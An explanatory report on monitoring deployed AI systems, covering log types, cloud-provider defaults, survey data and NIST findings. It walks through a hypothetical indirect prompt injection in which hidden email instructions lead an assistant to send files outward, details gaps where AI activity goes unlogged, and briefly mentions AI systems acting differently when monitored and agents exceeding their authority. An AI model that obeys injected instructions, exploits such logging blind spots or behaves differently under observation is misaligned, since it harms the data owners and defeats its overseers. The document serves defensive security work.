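# Missing monitoring of deployed AI systems and how attackers exploit it

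## What is AI-specific monitoring, and what does ordinary security monitoring miss?

In computer security, monitoring means recording what happens on an organisation's machines, networks and accounts, and reviewing those records for signs of trouble. For example, a firewall, which filters traffic between a network and the outside, logs which machine connected to which address. A mail server logs who wrote to whom, and a sign-in service logs who signed in and from where. AI-specific monitoring extends this practice to deployed AI systems. An organisation records and reviews what people ask a system and what the system returns, reads and does, in order to detect attacks or misuse.

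A deployed AI system is a model in use, together with everything connected to it. In an email assistant, for instance, the model takes in text and produces text. An application, which is ordinary software, puts together the text that goes to the model (the prompt) and uses the answer. The application draws on data sources such as the mailbox, a calendar or a shared drive. It may also have tools, which are other software it can operate at the model's request, for example to send a message or search the web. The system needs accounts to reach these data sources and tools. Sometimes it uses the user's own account, and sometimes it has a non-human identity, which is an account, key or token that belongs to software rather than a person. An AI agent is a system that carries out several steps and uses tools without anyone approving each step.

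The split between model and application matters for record-keeping because the model doesn't act on the outside world by itself. It produces text, and when that text includes a request to use a tool, the application carries out the request. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the word "harness" for all the code that runs between one model call and the next, and says audit evidence is produced or lost there. If the harness keeps no record, an investigator can't find out what happened by querying the model afterward.

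Security is only one reason to watch an AI system after launch. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sorted out the others for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published their work in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. From three workshops and a review of 87 papers they derived six categories:

- functionality monitoring (does the system still work as intended?)
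- operational monitoring (does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure?)
- human factors monitoring (is the system transparent to people, and is its output good?)
- security monitoring (is the system secure against attacks and misuse?)
- compliance monitoring (does it keep to laws, standards and directives?)
- large-scale impacts monitoring (does it promote human flourishing?)

Of the six categories of monitoring, security monitoring is the one most relevant to attackers, and an organisation can do plenty of the other five without doing any of it. Even an excellent dashboard of response times and customer ratings may give no sign that an unauthorised person is using the service. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between categories are loose. They class fragmented logging, where records are scattered across many machines and services, as an operational monitoring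 problem, though it hampers anyone investigating an attack just as much.

Governments have begun to ask for this kind of oversight in general terms. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and five partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK advised organisations to "establish ongoing visibility and assurance" over their agents. How much organisations can see depends on which records exist.

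### The layers of record

No single log covers a deployed AI system. Different pieces of software write different records, often for different teams, and each record has holes.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which AI systems the organisation runs, who is responsible for each, and what data, tools and accounts each can reach | Everything that happens once a system is running, and any system that nobody declared |
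| Audit log | Which account did what to a service, when, and often from which address | Usually the text of prompts and answers |
| Prompt log (cloud providers also call it a model invocation log) | The text that went to the model and the text that came back | Whether the application then did what the model requested |
| Retrieval record | Which emails, files or web pages the system fetched | What the material contained, unless the record includes a copy, and what effect it had on the answer |
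| Tool-call log | Which actions the system took through other software, in what order, and sometimes with what details and result | Why the model requested the action, and often whether the system had permission for it |
| Usage and cost | How many requests and how much text each account ran through the model, and the bill | What the requests were about, and any attack too small to move the totals |

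The inventory comes first because nobody can switch on logging for a system they don't know about. It usually misses shadow AI, the AI tools people use at work without the organisation's approval or knowledge. One workshop participant described the problem to Rao and colleagues as "Not knowing who's using what systems where", including on personal devices. Audit logs don't automatically cover these tools. The standard audit service from Microsoft records use of Microsoft's own assistants, but customers must turn on separate pay-as-you-go billing before it records use of other companies' AI applications.

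An audit log can record a call to an AI model without recording the prompt or the answer, which makes it different from a prompt log, although both are called logging. CloudTrail, the general audit log of the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), is on from the day a customer opens an account. It covers Bedrock, the AWS service for running models from many developers. The sample entry for a model call in AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* includes the user name, the time, the internet address the call came from and the name of the model, but no prompt or answer. CloudTrail leaves out calls to agents and document collections until the customer configures it to include them, because AWS classes them as high-volume events. AWS charges extra for logging them.

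The customer needs another feature to record the text itself. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes a prompt log that contains the full request, the full response, the caller's identity and a count of tokens (the fragments of text that providers use to measure usage). AWS leaves this log off by default. The log also covers only calls made through one of the service's endpoints (the network addresses that programs use to reach it), so it doesn't record text from an application that uses a different endpoint, even when the customer believes the log is on.

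Microsoft divides logging jobs among its products differently. According to its documentation, when somebody uses Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, the audit log records the user, the time, the program, and a reference to each file, email or site that Copilot consulted. The log therefore also serves as a retrieval record, which AWS's default log does not. The conversation appears in it only as message numbers, each marked as a question or an answer. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft says that the audit log holds an identifier for the transcript but not the transcript itself, and that a separate product attempts to fetch the text. This is why the table's rows are jobs rather than products. Two companies that both say they have audit logging for their AI may be recording quite different things, and it is possible that neither has any of the text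 of its staff's conversations with the model.

Developers who build their own applications face the same choice in their tools. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the records that software keeps of its own running. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines separate entries for model calls, retrievals and tool calls. By default, applications that follow these conventions record no instructions, inputs or outputs. A tool's name is a recommended field, but the details sent to the tool, the result it returned and the list of retrieved documents are all optional. The stated reasons are storage costs, because such content is bulky, and privacy rules, because it is often sensitive. These are fair reasons for an engineer who mainly cares whether the application is fast and free of errors, but a security investigator wants the omitted fields.

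Usage and cost records are the crudest of the six and the most widely kept, partly because they are needed for billing. They are mostly useful for detecting LLMjacking, in which criminals use stolen credentials to run language models at the account holder's expense. Large-scale LLMjacking changes the usage and cost totals, but an attack that uses a single malicious email is too small to show up in them.

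### One email, four records

Suppose an accounts clerk asks an assistant every morning to summarise her overnight mail. The assistant can read her mailbox, search the company's shared files and send messages in her name. One night a stranger sends her an email containing hidden instructions, which she won't notice but the model will read, to find certain files and send them to an outside address. When she asks for her summary in the morning, the assistant gives her a good one and also sends the files.

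In an attack like this, called indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows them. The attack works because language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, as Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* explains in its report on an industry consortium's briefing. According to the briefing, prompt injection was a recurring problem in live systems by 2025. The example of the clerk is hypothetical.

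If the assistant runs in a supplier's cloud, the office firewall records the clerk's encrypted connection to that supplier, which looks much like the previous day's. The file search and the outgoing email both happen inside the cloud, so they never cross the office network. If the company hosts the assistant itself, the firewall records a connection to the model provider and another to the mail server, both of which are permitted destinations. In either case, the log contains addresses, times and volumes. A mail filter that inspects attachments might stop the message if the files match one of its rules, but its record would list the clerk as the sender because the message went out in her name.

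Research tools that monitor AI agents from outside can go deeper than a firewall and still lack context. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of the records that agents leave. Some of the tools in those studies collect data at a boundary, such as where the application meets the operating system or a gateway. They pick up activity that the application doesn't report about itself, but somebody has to work out afterwards which agent, doing which task, caused a given event.

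The audit log's usefulness would depend on the supplier. An AWS-style entry records that the assistant's account called a certain model at 8:02, as it does every morning. A Microsoft-style entry records that the clerk used the assistant at that time, and lists the stranger's email and the shared files among the things it read. That is a useful lead for someone who knows to look for it, since summarising mail doesn't normally involve the shared drive. Microsoft also includes a field that shows whether its own detector found an injection attempt in a particular item. If the detector catches the email, the log practically identifies it as the source of the attack. If the detector misses it, the entry looks like routine use with a few extra files. Meanwhile, the mail server's log shows that the clerk's account sent an email with attachments to an outside address, so an investigator with no other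 evidence might reasonably suspect the clerk.

A prompt log would contain the instructions themselves. The application copied the stranger's email into the prompt, so the log has the whole email, including the part the clerk couldn't see. It also has the model's response, which includes the summary and the requests to search the drive and send a message. An analyst can use this record to identify what caused the incident. The log is weaker evidence of what followed, because a request from the model doesn't prove that the application acted on it. Many applications pass the result of each tool call back to the model, so the next log entry contains that result, but there may be no next entry if the assistant's last action is sending the message.

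The tool-call log would also show that the assistant read the mailbox, ran a search, opened several files and sent a message. If the developers chose to keep the details, the log would include the recipient's address, the file names and a confirmation that the message went out. The sent message stands out at once next to a request for a summary, and a simple automatic rule could have flagged it. Under the OpenTelemetry defaults, though, the log might contain little more than the tools' names and the times they ran. The company would then know that its assistant sent something, but not what it sent or to whom.

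An investigator needs both the tool-call log, which confirms that the files were sent, and the prompt log, which contains the email that prompted the assistant to send them, as well as a way to match their entries. OpenTelemetry has fields for this, with one identifier for the conversation and another for each tool call. If an application doesn't fill them in, the investigator has to match entries by time, which is harder when a hundred employees all ask for summaries at eight in the morning.

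Even good records tend to lack the agent's stated reasons for an action and the permissions under which it acted. Wang and colleagues found that agent logs commonly keep inputs, outputs and running conditions, but far fewer keep the reasons or permissions. Researchers have tried to reconstruct the reasons from the inputs and outputs, but these reconstructions are only inferences. For the clerk's company, the missing permissions would probably be the bigger problem. Management will first ask whether the assistant was ever supposed to write to outside addresses, and the answer may be in a configuration page that somebody has since changed.

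### Recording, detection and response

Keeping all of these records would not by itself have saved the files, because logs don't help detect an attack if nobody reads them. They are still very useful afterwards, when the company wants to know what was taken and who else received the same email. But recording, detection and response are separate tasks, and an organisation can pay for one without having the others.

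AWS sells recording and detection as separate services. CloudTrail records activity, and GuardDuty searches those records for suspicious patterns if the customer enables it. AWS gives the example of a user who signs in from a new location and removes a model's safety filters. GuardDuty then raises an alert, but the response depends on the customer. Someone has to be on duty, understand the alert, and have the authority to suspend an assistant that a whole department relies on. Participants in the NIST workshops were unsure who would have that authority. Rao and colleagues quote one who asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

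The three also differ in timing. The clerk's assistant takes perhaps a few seconds to read the email and send the files. A person who reviews the logs the next day learns about it a day late. An automatic alert might arrive within a minute, too late for these files but early enough to stop the same email from working on the next forty mailboxes. Only a check that holds the message before it leaves would keep the files from leaking, and such a check is a control rather than monitoring. Late reviews can also fail because logs expire. Microsoft keeps Copilot audit logs for 180 days by default, so a company that first hears of the leak from a customer eight months later may find that the relevant entries are gone.

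Even complete logs can be hard to interpret. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a benchmark that uses logs from failed runs by groups of cooperating agents to test whether a method can find the step that caused the failure. The best of three initial methods picked the right step in 14.2% of cases. Later methods may do better. These were also ordinary failures rather than attacks, and an injected instruction in plain language may be easier to spot than a subtle planning error. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that logging everything would be enough to detect attacks.

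Researchers can record what attackers do, without relying on victims' records, by setting up a honeypot, which is a decoy system or credential. Because a honeypot has no legitimate users, almost all activity on it is of interest, and there is little need to separate attacks from normal use. An organisation's own assistant does have legitimate users, so someone must still work out whether a hundred summaries requested at eight in the morning are an attack or ordinary work.

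### Missing monitoring, missing access control and flawed software

The clerk's company had three weaknesses. The assistant followed instructions from a stranger's email, which is a flaw in the software, or arguably in the kind of model it uses. The assistant was also allowed to search shared files and write to any address, which is a problem of access control, the rules that decide who or what may use a system or its data. If nobody kept or read the records, the company also lacked monitoring. Accounts of an incident can easily treat these weaknesses as one, especially when the headline is that an AI leaked some files.

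The flaw, the permission and the missing monitoring are separate weaknesses, and fixing each one alone has a different effect. If the supplier repairs the flaw, so that the assistant no longer treats the text of an email as instructions, the attack fails whether or not anyone keeps logs. If the flaw stays but the company withdraws the permission to write to outside addresses, the assistant still follows the email and tries to send the files, but the attempt fails. If the company only adds monitoring, the files still leave and the company finds out, perhaps within a minute or perhaps after a month.

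Access control and sound software prevent attacks, while monitoring mostly limits how long an attack runs and how many people it reaches. An incident at an organisation without logs is therefore not in itself evidence that the missing logs caused it. If a chatbot is open to the internet without a password, access control has failed whether or not prompts were logged. Similarly, logging would not have kept a thief from taking a badly guarded key. To blame missing monitoring, one has to identify a period when a record would have shown the attack and somebody could have stopped it.

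An agent can exceed its authority without an outside attacker, as when an agent with too much access does damage during ordinary operation. Help Net Security reports this as a risk in its own right. It is a different problem from an outside attack, though the same tool-call log would help uncover it.

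## How many organisations lack monitoring of their AI systems?

There seems to be no direct count of the organisations that keep and read the records described above. Existing surveys cover only related questions, such as whether a company has security practices for AI, or whether its security team can see which AI tools staff use. Depending on the survey, 5% to 68% of organisations say they have the practice or visibility in question. Much of that range comes from differences in wording and respondents, so each percentage below appears with its question.

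### A random sample of UK businesses

The most reliable figures come from the UK, where the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office commission a yearly cyber security survey. For DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the research company Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone. Ipsos drew the businesses at random from a commercial database and weighted the answers to match the national mix of sizes, sectors and regions. Random selection matters because people who volunteer for a security survey have probably thought about security more than most. Ipsos left out sole traders, most public bodies, and businesses with no IT or online presence.

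This edition was the first with a section on AI, which had only two questions. Interviewers first asked which of several statements best described the organisation's use of AI tools, "at any level and for any task". Among businesses, 21% had adopted some tools, 4% were adopting them, and 6% were actively considering it, or 31% in total. Another 45% said AI wasn't relevant to them.

Interviewers put the second question only to that 31%, asking whether the business had "specific cyber security practices or processes in place" to manage the risks of using AI. Of these, 24% said yes. Another 38% said they had none but might introduce some within 12 months, and 31% said they had none and no plans to introduce any. In its main report, DSIT describes the 38% as planning to introduce such practices, but the questionnaire in its technical report has the weaker wording "may implement".

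About 7% of all UK businesses have security practices for AI (24% of 31%, or 7.4%). DSIT puts the number of UK businesses with employees at about 1.4 million, so 7.4% would be roughly 105,000 businesses. Most of the other 93% have no AI and no active plans to get any, so not all of them are exposed. About 21% of all businesses answered no to the second question, whether or not they were considering acting later.

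The 24% includes businesses that had not yet adopted AI, about a third of those that answered, so it isn't the share of AI users with security practices. DSIT's report doesn't separate the two groups, but the share among users could be at most about 35% (7.4 out of every 21), if every yes came from a business that already used AI. It would be 24% if users and non-users said yes equally often, and lower if non-users said yes more often. A cautious firm might write its rules before it buys any AI, but that seems unlikely to be the general pattern.

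Between a quarter and a little over a third of UK businesses that used AI in late 2025 probably had security practices for it. The rest had none, or the person interviewed by phone didn't know of any. Based on the effective sample size that DSIT publishes, the 24% figure should have a sampling error of about four percentage points either way.

DSIT's report breaks down AI adoption by business size (39% of medium and 45% of large businesses had adopted some tools), but not the 24% figure. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees make up about 97% of UK employers, so they dominate the overall result even though Ipsos oversampled larger ones. In businesses with fewer than ten employees, only 3% of respondents had an IT job, and more than half were owners, chief executives or other senior managers.

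Larger businesses are much more likely to do ordinary security monitoring. DSIT found that 48% of all UK businesses did some, compared with 80% of medium and 91% of large ones. It used a broad definition, counting any business that used a security monitoring tool or monitored user activity in any way. Practices for AI may well become more common with size too, in which case 24% understates what large companies do. About half of UK businesses do no security monitoring at all, so any AI tools they use also go unmonitored.

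### What respondents mean by a security practice

The 24% covers any kind of practice, including but not limited to monitoring. An organisation could answer yes because it has a one-page rule telling staff not to paste customer records into ChatGPT. An earlier government survey, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), gives some idea of what people have in mind when they answer. IFF Research interviewed 350 businesses for it in January and February 2024, all of which used AI or planned to. Among the 239 current users, 40% had cyber security practices specifically for their AI, 47% did not, and 13% were unsure.

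The interviewers then asked 150 businesses that had or planned such practices what they were or would be. The most common answer, at 27%, was "firewalls for AI". This could mean anything from an ordinary network firewall to a product that filters prompts, and only the second is likely to record much about the AI. Making sure that personal data didn't go to third parties was second (19%), followed by using an external provider (9%), and passwords and usage policies (7% each). A few businesses mentioned cyber insurance. Another 29% couldn't say what the practices were.

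DSIT's list of answers includes no prompt logs, tool-call logs or reviews of what an AI system had done. The closest answer, mentioned by 5%, was products that use AI to look for signs of attack, but these monitor the network rather than the AI system. Some of the external providers may have kept logs without their customers knowing. Even so, if the 2025 respondents had similar things in mind, the share of UK businesses with AI-specific monitoring must be well below the share with AI security practices.

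The figures can also overstate how many organisations lack monitoring. A company whose general security tools also record Copilot use might truthfully answer that it has no AI-specific practices. In 2024, one in ten of the businesses without such practices gave roughly that explanation. But DSIT warns in its technical report that organisations may give answers that flatter them, and a vague question about "practices" makes that easy.

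The fall from 40% in 2024 to 24% in 2025 probably reflects differences in who was surveyed rather than a real decline. The 40% covers only businesses that already used AI. The 2024 sample also over-represented medium and large businesses, and DSIT did not weight it because it was too small, so it cautions that the results do not represent businesses in general. Participants were also unusually security-minded, as 55% had used security monitoring tools in the past year, compared with 30% in the 2023 national survey. Among micro businesses (fewer than ten employees), 31% of AI users had AI-specific practices in 2024. That is within the range of 24% to 35% calculated above for late 2025, so there is no clear sign of change.

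### The industry surveys of 2026

Companies that sell security and monitoring software sponsor most of the other surveys, which cover a different sort of organisation. DSIT notes that such surveys often reach only larger organisations with their own IT or security staff. The difference shows in AI use. In the survey behind Check Point's *2026 Cloud Security Report* (2026), 70% of organisations ran generative AI in live operation, while only 21% of UK businesses had adopted any AI tools.

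Check Point, a security software company, and the industry publisher Cybersecurity Insiders surveyed 1,042 cybersecurity and IT professionals in early 2026 for a joint report, according to IT Security Guru's *Most Organisations Can’t See Their AI Traffic* (2026). The survey asked how much visibility the security team had into all the generative AI tools and services in use across the organisation. Only 5% said full, 18% good, 40% partial, 26% limited and 11% none.

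Check Point led with the 5% that reported full visibility, and wrote that the other 95% were making decisions from an incomplete map. It could just as accurately have led with the 77% that lacked good visibility, the 37% that had limited visibility or none, or the 11% that had none. Few organisations could honestly claim to see every AI tool that every employee uses, including on personal phones, so the 5% reflects how demanding the word "full" is more than how many organisations have no visibility.

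The company also described the result more broadly than the question allows. Its report says the 5% have full visibility of which tools employees use, what data the tools access and where the data goes afterwards, but the printed question covers only the tools and services. An organisation could have a thorough list of its AI tools and still have no record of what happened inside them.

Check Point's figures on policy are more useful because they distinguish having a policy from enforcing it. IT Security Guru reports that 45% of organisations in the same survey had documented AI security policies, but only 14% actively enforced and audited them.

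DigiCert, which sells digital certificates and related identity services, got much more reassuring answers from a broadly similar group. Propeller Insights surveyed 1,001 IT and cybersecurity decision makers in the US, the UK and Australia for the company in May 2026 (DigiCert, 2026). According to DigiCert's *AI Trust Outlook*, 52% of organisations maintain "centralized monitoring with regular executive reporting", and 53% can fully trace AI decisions to the underlying models and source data.

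Both measures are awkward. The first combines two things, so a company that monitors its AI carefully but never briefs its executives falls outside the 52%. eWeek's *AI Governance Gap Widens as Enterprises Report Security Incidents* (2026) describes the remainder as "almost half" of organisations lacking centralised visibility, which doesn't quite follow. In the question about tracing decisions, "source data" could mean the documents a system retrieved for a particular answer or the data the developer used to train the model. Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so few of their customers could trace anything back to it. The 53% were presumably thinking of retrieved documents, or had not tried to trace a decision.

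Splunk sells software for observability, the engineers' term for working out what a system is doing from the records it produces. Its owner, Cisco, published Splunk's *State of Observability* report on 20 October 2026, based on a survey of 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering across ten countries. According to IT-Online's *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (2026), 87% called monitoring AI a priority for their organisation, but 56% couldn't measure things like the quality of a model's responses. While 85% thought visibility into hallucinations (answers a model has made up) was important, only 58% claimed to be effective at it.

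In the terms Rao and colleagues used for NIST, this is functionality monitoring rather than security monitoring, so it doesn't measure whether anyone would notice an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* followed the hallucination figures with the example of an attacker who tricks an agent into revealing sensitive data, but an organisation could be good at catching wrong answers and miss that attack completely. The 58% is still weak evidence of record-keeping. Somebody has to look at answers to catch a made-up one, so some of these organisations presumably keep the text, though the engineers may hold it rather than the security team. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) adds that about half of the respondents said their observability tools weren't built to watch AI.

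All three companies have a commercial interest in the results. Check Point recommends the kind of unified security architecture that it sells. DigiCert, whose business is digital identity, highlights that four in ten organisations have given unique digital identities to at least some of their AI agents. ITmedia's *AIにコードを書かせ放題で大丈夫？* reports that Splunk put an agent-monitoring product on general sale at its conference in September 2026. The survey came out about a month later. These interests are a reason to read the questions closely, but not to dismiss the gap, because DSIT, which has nothing to sell, found that most businesses using or considering AI had no security practices for it.

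### Claimed and actual visibility

In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 68% of organisations claimed strong visibility of their AI agents, yet 82% had discovered agents they hadn't known about. If both percentages cover the same respondents, at least half of the organisations must be in both groups, because the two figures add up to 150%.

These organisations may still have been right to claim strong visibility. An inventory is meant to find unknown agents, and a company that searched its systems last month, found six and shut them down might reasonably describe its visibility as strong today. The claim would be harder to defend if the company had learned of an agent from an unexplained bill or a customer complaint. The two percentages don't show how the agents were found. They do show that most organisations had agents running unnoticed for some time, and nobody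 could have been deliberately reviewing the logs of an agent they didn't know existed.

Splunk's survey shows a smaller conflict of the same kind. 58% of respondents said they were effective at seeing hallucinations and 56% said they couldn't measure response quality, so at least 14% gave both answers, again assuming that everyone answered both questions. It is hard to see how a team could reliably catch made-up answers without measuring response quality. These teams may rely on complaints from users, or they may have overstated how effective they are.

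A deeper problem with questions about visibility is that respondents have to estimate the size of something they can't see. A security team that has never looked for browser-based AI assistants may sincerely report good visibility. If it then looks and finds forty, it may report only partial visibility the following year. Self-rated visibility can therefore fall as monitoring improves, and a diligent team with a low score may face less danger than a complacent team with a high one.

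### The incident figures

Check Point reports that 54% of organisations have confirmed at least one AI-related security incident and another 24% suspect one, a total of 78%. DigiCert also reports 78%, but it counted organisations that had either experienced an AI-related incident or identified an AI-related vulnerability, so the match is a coincidence. Unlike Check Point's figure, DigiCert's includes organisations that only found and repaired a weakness before any attacker used it, which it would be odd to treat as a security failure.

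Neither number is a count of attacks on deployed AI systems. The most common incident in the Check Point survey was the discovery of unauthorised or shadow AI use, which 41% of organisations reported. Next, at 37%, was the use of AI-generated content in an attack, such as phishing or deepfakes, which can target a company that has no AI. The third, at 32%, was sensitive data leaking to or through AI services, which could result from an attack or from an employee pasting a contract into a chatbot. Similarly, DigiCert's field chief technology officer, Mike Nelson, described four types of incident to TechBuzz (2026), the first of which was employees feeding sensitive company information into AI.

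Half of the incidents in Check Point's 54% were minor (27% of organisations). Another 19% of organisations had a moderate incident and 8% a severe one. The question, as printed, was about the most significant incident the organisation had experienced, with no time limit. IT Security Guru reported the 54% as incidents "in the past year", which makes the rate look higher than the question can support.

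The research firm Gartner surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders and asked about each type of attack separately. According to eWeek, 62% had experienced a deepfake attack in the previous 12 months, 32% adversarial prompting (attempts to manipulate a model through what it reads) and 29% attacks on the infrastructure of their AI applications. Only the last two are attacks on an organisation's own AI, and each was about half as common as deepfakes. These figures are self-reported, and an organisation without prompt logs would have trouble noticing adversarial prompting.

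That applies to Check Point's 24% too. The company writes that these organisations suspected an incident but lacked the telemetry (automatically collected records) to confirm it. If so, this would be the most direct evidence of missing monitoring in any of the surveys, because these organisations had a reason to investigate and didn't have the records they needed. But the answer on the chart is only "suspected unconfirmed", so some respondents may have had the records and not finished the investigation, or decided it wasn't worth the effort.

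### Why the answers differ, and what nobody counted

| Survey | Who answered | What a yes meant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, 2025/2026 | UK businesses using, adopting or considering AI, from a random sample of 2,112 | Has specific security practices or processes for AI risks | 24% |
| DSIT, 2024 | 239 UK businesses using AI, not representative | Has specific security practices or processes for the AI it uses | 40% |
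| Check Point | 1,042 security and IT professionals | Security team has full visibility of all generative AI tools in use | 5% |
| IT Security Guru, on the same survey | The same 1,042 | Actively enforces and audits its AI security policies | 14% |
| DigiCert | 1,001 IT and security decision makers in three countries | Has central monitoring and regular reports to executives | 52% |
| DigiCert | The same 1,001 | Can fully trace AI decisions to models and source data | 53% |
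| Cloud Security Alliance | Organisations in an industry body's survey | Claims strong visibility of its AI agents | 68% |
| IT-Online, on Splunk's survey | 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff in ten countries | Claims to be effective at seeing hallucinations | 58% |

Company size explains part of the spread, but not why Check Point found 5% and DigiCert 53% when each surveyed about a thousand IT and security professionals. The surveys differ more in what respondents had to claim. Seeing every AI tool in a company is much harder than having a monitoring system for the tools it already knows about. The lowest result in the table is for complete coverage, and the highest is for a favourable opinion of one's own coverage. Shares of around half come from questions that respondents could answer by thinking only of their organisation's main, approved systems.

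None of these figures measures the share of organisations that log prompts or tool calls, or the share that review those logs. The UK survey's two AI questions don't mention logs. DigiCert's 52% may be the closest, since central monitoring would normally involve records of some kind, but an organisation could qualify with only a dashboard of usage and cost totals. Check Point's 14% includes auditing, but auditing a policy could mean checking once a year that employees have signed it.

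A better survey would ask about one named system at a time, such as the organisation's most widely used assistant. It would ask whether the prompt log is on, whether the tool-call log records the details of each action or only the tool names, how long the records last, and when somebody last read them for security reasons. Many respondents would have to check. A manager who knows that the company "has logging" could easily give the wrong answer in good faith, given the defaults and gaps in services like AWS's prompt log.

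Until someone asks those questions, the UK data give a rough upper limit for one country. At most about 35% of UK businesses using AI could have said in late 2025 that they had a specific security practice for AI. A business that reviewed its AI logs for signs of attack would most likely say it had one, unless it considered those logs part of its general security. The share that reviews such logs is probably much smaller than 35%, because many of the practices businesses described in 2024 were passwords, policies and firewalls.

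## Why do organisations not monitor the AI they use?

There seems to be no survey of organisations on why they don't log or review their use of AI. The closest substitute is the NIST report by Rao and colleagues, which collects experts' views on the obstacles to monitoring. The documentation for the main AI services is also useful, because some gaps in monitoring come from how the products work and would affect even a customer who wanted to monitor.

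### What the NIST workshops found

Rao and colleagues started with 23 papers, a list that eventually grew to 87, and held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One of the first two had 33 staff from federal agencies, and the other had 26 experts from universities, civil society and industry. The third, with NIST's AI Consortium, had 157 attendees. These figures add up to 216, although an appendix puts the total at over 250. Rao and colleagues also thank about 200 outside experts and participants from more than ten agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme.

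The workshops are a good way to find out which obstacles exist, but not how common each one is. The report doesn't give the number of participants who raised each barrier. At the largest workshop, about 84 people described themselves as academic researchers and only about 42 as deployers or distributors of AI systems, though they could choose more than one role. NIST also limited invitations to the small workshops to people with some insight into monitoring. A company that has never thought about monitoring its chatbot is unlikely to have sent anyone, so the workshops probably under-represent inattention, which may be the most common reason.

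Participants complained that there were no trusted standards for what to measure or which tools to use. One asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Participants could also see little of what suppliers' applications did with their data, and they struggled to check new features as fast as vendors released them. Incentives to monitor were weak because customers may not want to pay extra for it and developers are in a hurry to release products. Several participants mentioned cost, and others had trouble hiring or training people to do the work. Some worried that monitoring would itself invade users' privacy.

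Not all of these barriers explain why an organisation would miss an attack. The lack of agreed metrics is a serious problem for measuring whether a model's answers are getting worse, but a company doesn't need a standard to log prompts or notice that its assistant has sent files to a stranger. The shortage of skilled people seems more relevant. Rao and colleagues quote Musser and colleagues' warning that security teams may lack the expertise to identify attacks on AI.

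The report's section on security names only one barrier specific to security, which is that AI systems may behave deceptively, for example by acting differently when they are monitored. This barrier concerns models that work against their own operators, so it doesn't explain why a company would overlook a criminal using a stolen key or an email containing hidden instructions.

Fragmented logs make monitoring harder, because someone has to collect the scattered records before anyone can follow a single request from start to finish. Following a request is harder still with groups of agents, because messages between them take time to arrive and no one can record the state of every agent at the same instant.

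### Logs that start switched off

The simplest technical cause is that many logs are off until somebody turns them on. AWS leaves Bedrock's prompt log off by default, and customers must turn it on separately for each account and each Region (a geographical group of data centres). A company that uses five accounts in three Regions therefore has to turn the log on 15 times. If a team then opens a sixth account for an experiment, that account starts with no prompt log.

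Customers who move to Bedrock's newer endpoint, bedrock-mantle, can lose even more of the record. The prompt log works only with the older endpoint, bedrock-runtime. According to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*, the audit log also omits model calls through bedrock-mantle unless the customer turns on logging for them and pays for it. Searches and alerts written for the older endpoint may also miss bedrock-mantle events, because those events have a different source name.

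A developer could therefore move an application to the newer endpoint for good technical reasons and leave the security team with neither record. The activity would still appear on the bill. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands IAM principal cost allocation to the bedrock-mantle endpoint* (2026) announced in August that customers could assign this endpoint's costs to individual users and roles. The finance department may then see who is incurring charges before the security team has any record of the calls. This is an example of the trouble that the NIST participants had in keeping up with vendors.

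Google Cloud has similar defaults. Its *Log and share requests and responses* explains that the log of prompts and answers is off until the customer configures it for a particular model and location. Customers must turn on the audit log of model calls separately. According to the comparison in Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, the audit log records the caller's identity and address but no text, while the prompt log records the text but not the caller. Even with both on, an investigator has to match the two to find out who wrote a suspicious prompt.

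At Microsoft, the answer depends on the product. Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI* says that its cloud collects basic measurements automatically, but it doesn't collect the more detailed resource logs until the customer creates a setting for them. Elastic's *Microsoft Foundry Integration* adds that the default logging in Foundry, Microsoft's service for building on AI models, leaves out inputs and outputs. To record them, customers have to route their traffic through an additional gateway product. (Elastic sells software for searching logs, so it has an interest in customers collecting more of them.)

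Microsoft 365 Copilot is an exception, as Microsoft stores its prompts and responses in hidden folders in users' mailboxes. These folders are separate from the audit log, so a security analyst who searches only that log could easily conclude that the company has no record of the text. The tools for finding it are mainly meant for compliance and legal staff.

Retention periods have defaults too. *Control 3.1*, an unofficial guide to Copilot's audit settings, explains that Microsoft's premium audit service keeps email and file records for a year, but still keeps Copilot records for only 180 days unless customers write their own policy. A manager who has paid for a year of audit logs might reasonably assume that Copilot was included.

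Defaults explain missing logs only where nobody made a decision. A company could also have considered the privacy risk of logging prompts and left the log off on purpose. The cloud providers don't appear to publish how many customers change these settings, so it is hard to say how often either happens.

### What suppliers leave out

A customer can't add its own logging to an assistant that a supplier hosts. It sees only the records the supplier exports and has to trust that they are complete. Suppliers also add records long after the product is in use. For example, Microsoft's *MC1169075* (2025) announced that, between late October and mid-November 2025, the Microsoft 365 audit log would start to include administrators' actions on Copilot agents, such as deploying an agent or changing its settings.

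Sometimes a supplier's log also lacks entries that it is supposed to have. In July 2025 Zack Korman, who was developing a product for the security company Pistachio, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the file appearing in the audit log. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he writes that the omission depended on how the user phrased the request and could happen by chance. Copilot can open only files that its user is already allowed to read, so the fault didn't give anyone new access. But an employee collecting confidential files before leaving for a competitor could have read them through Copilot without leaving the expected record.

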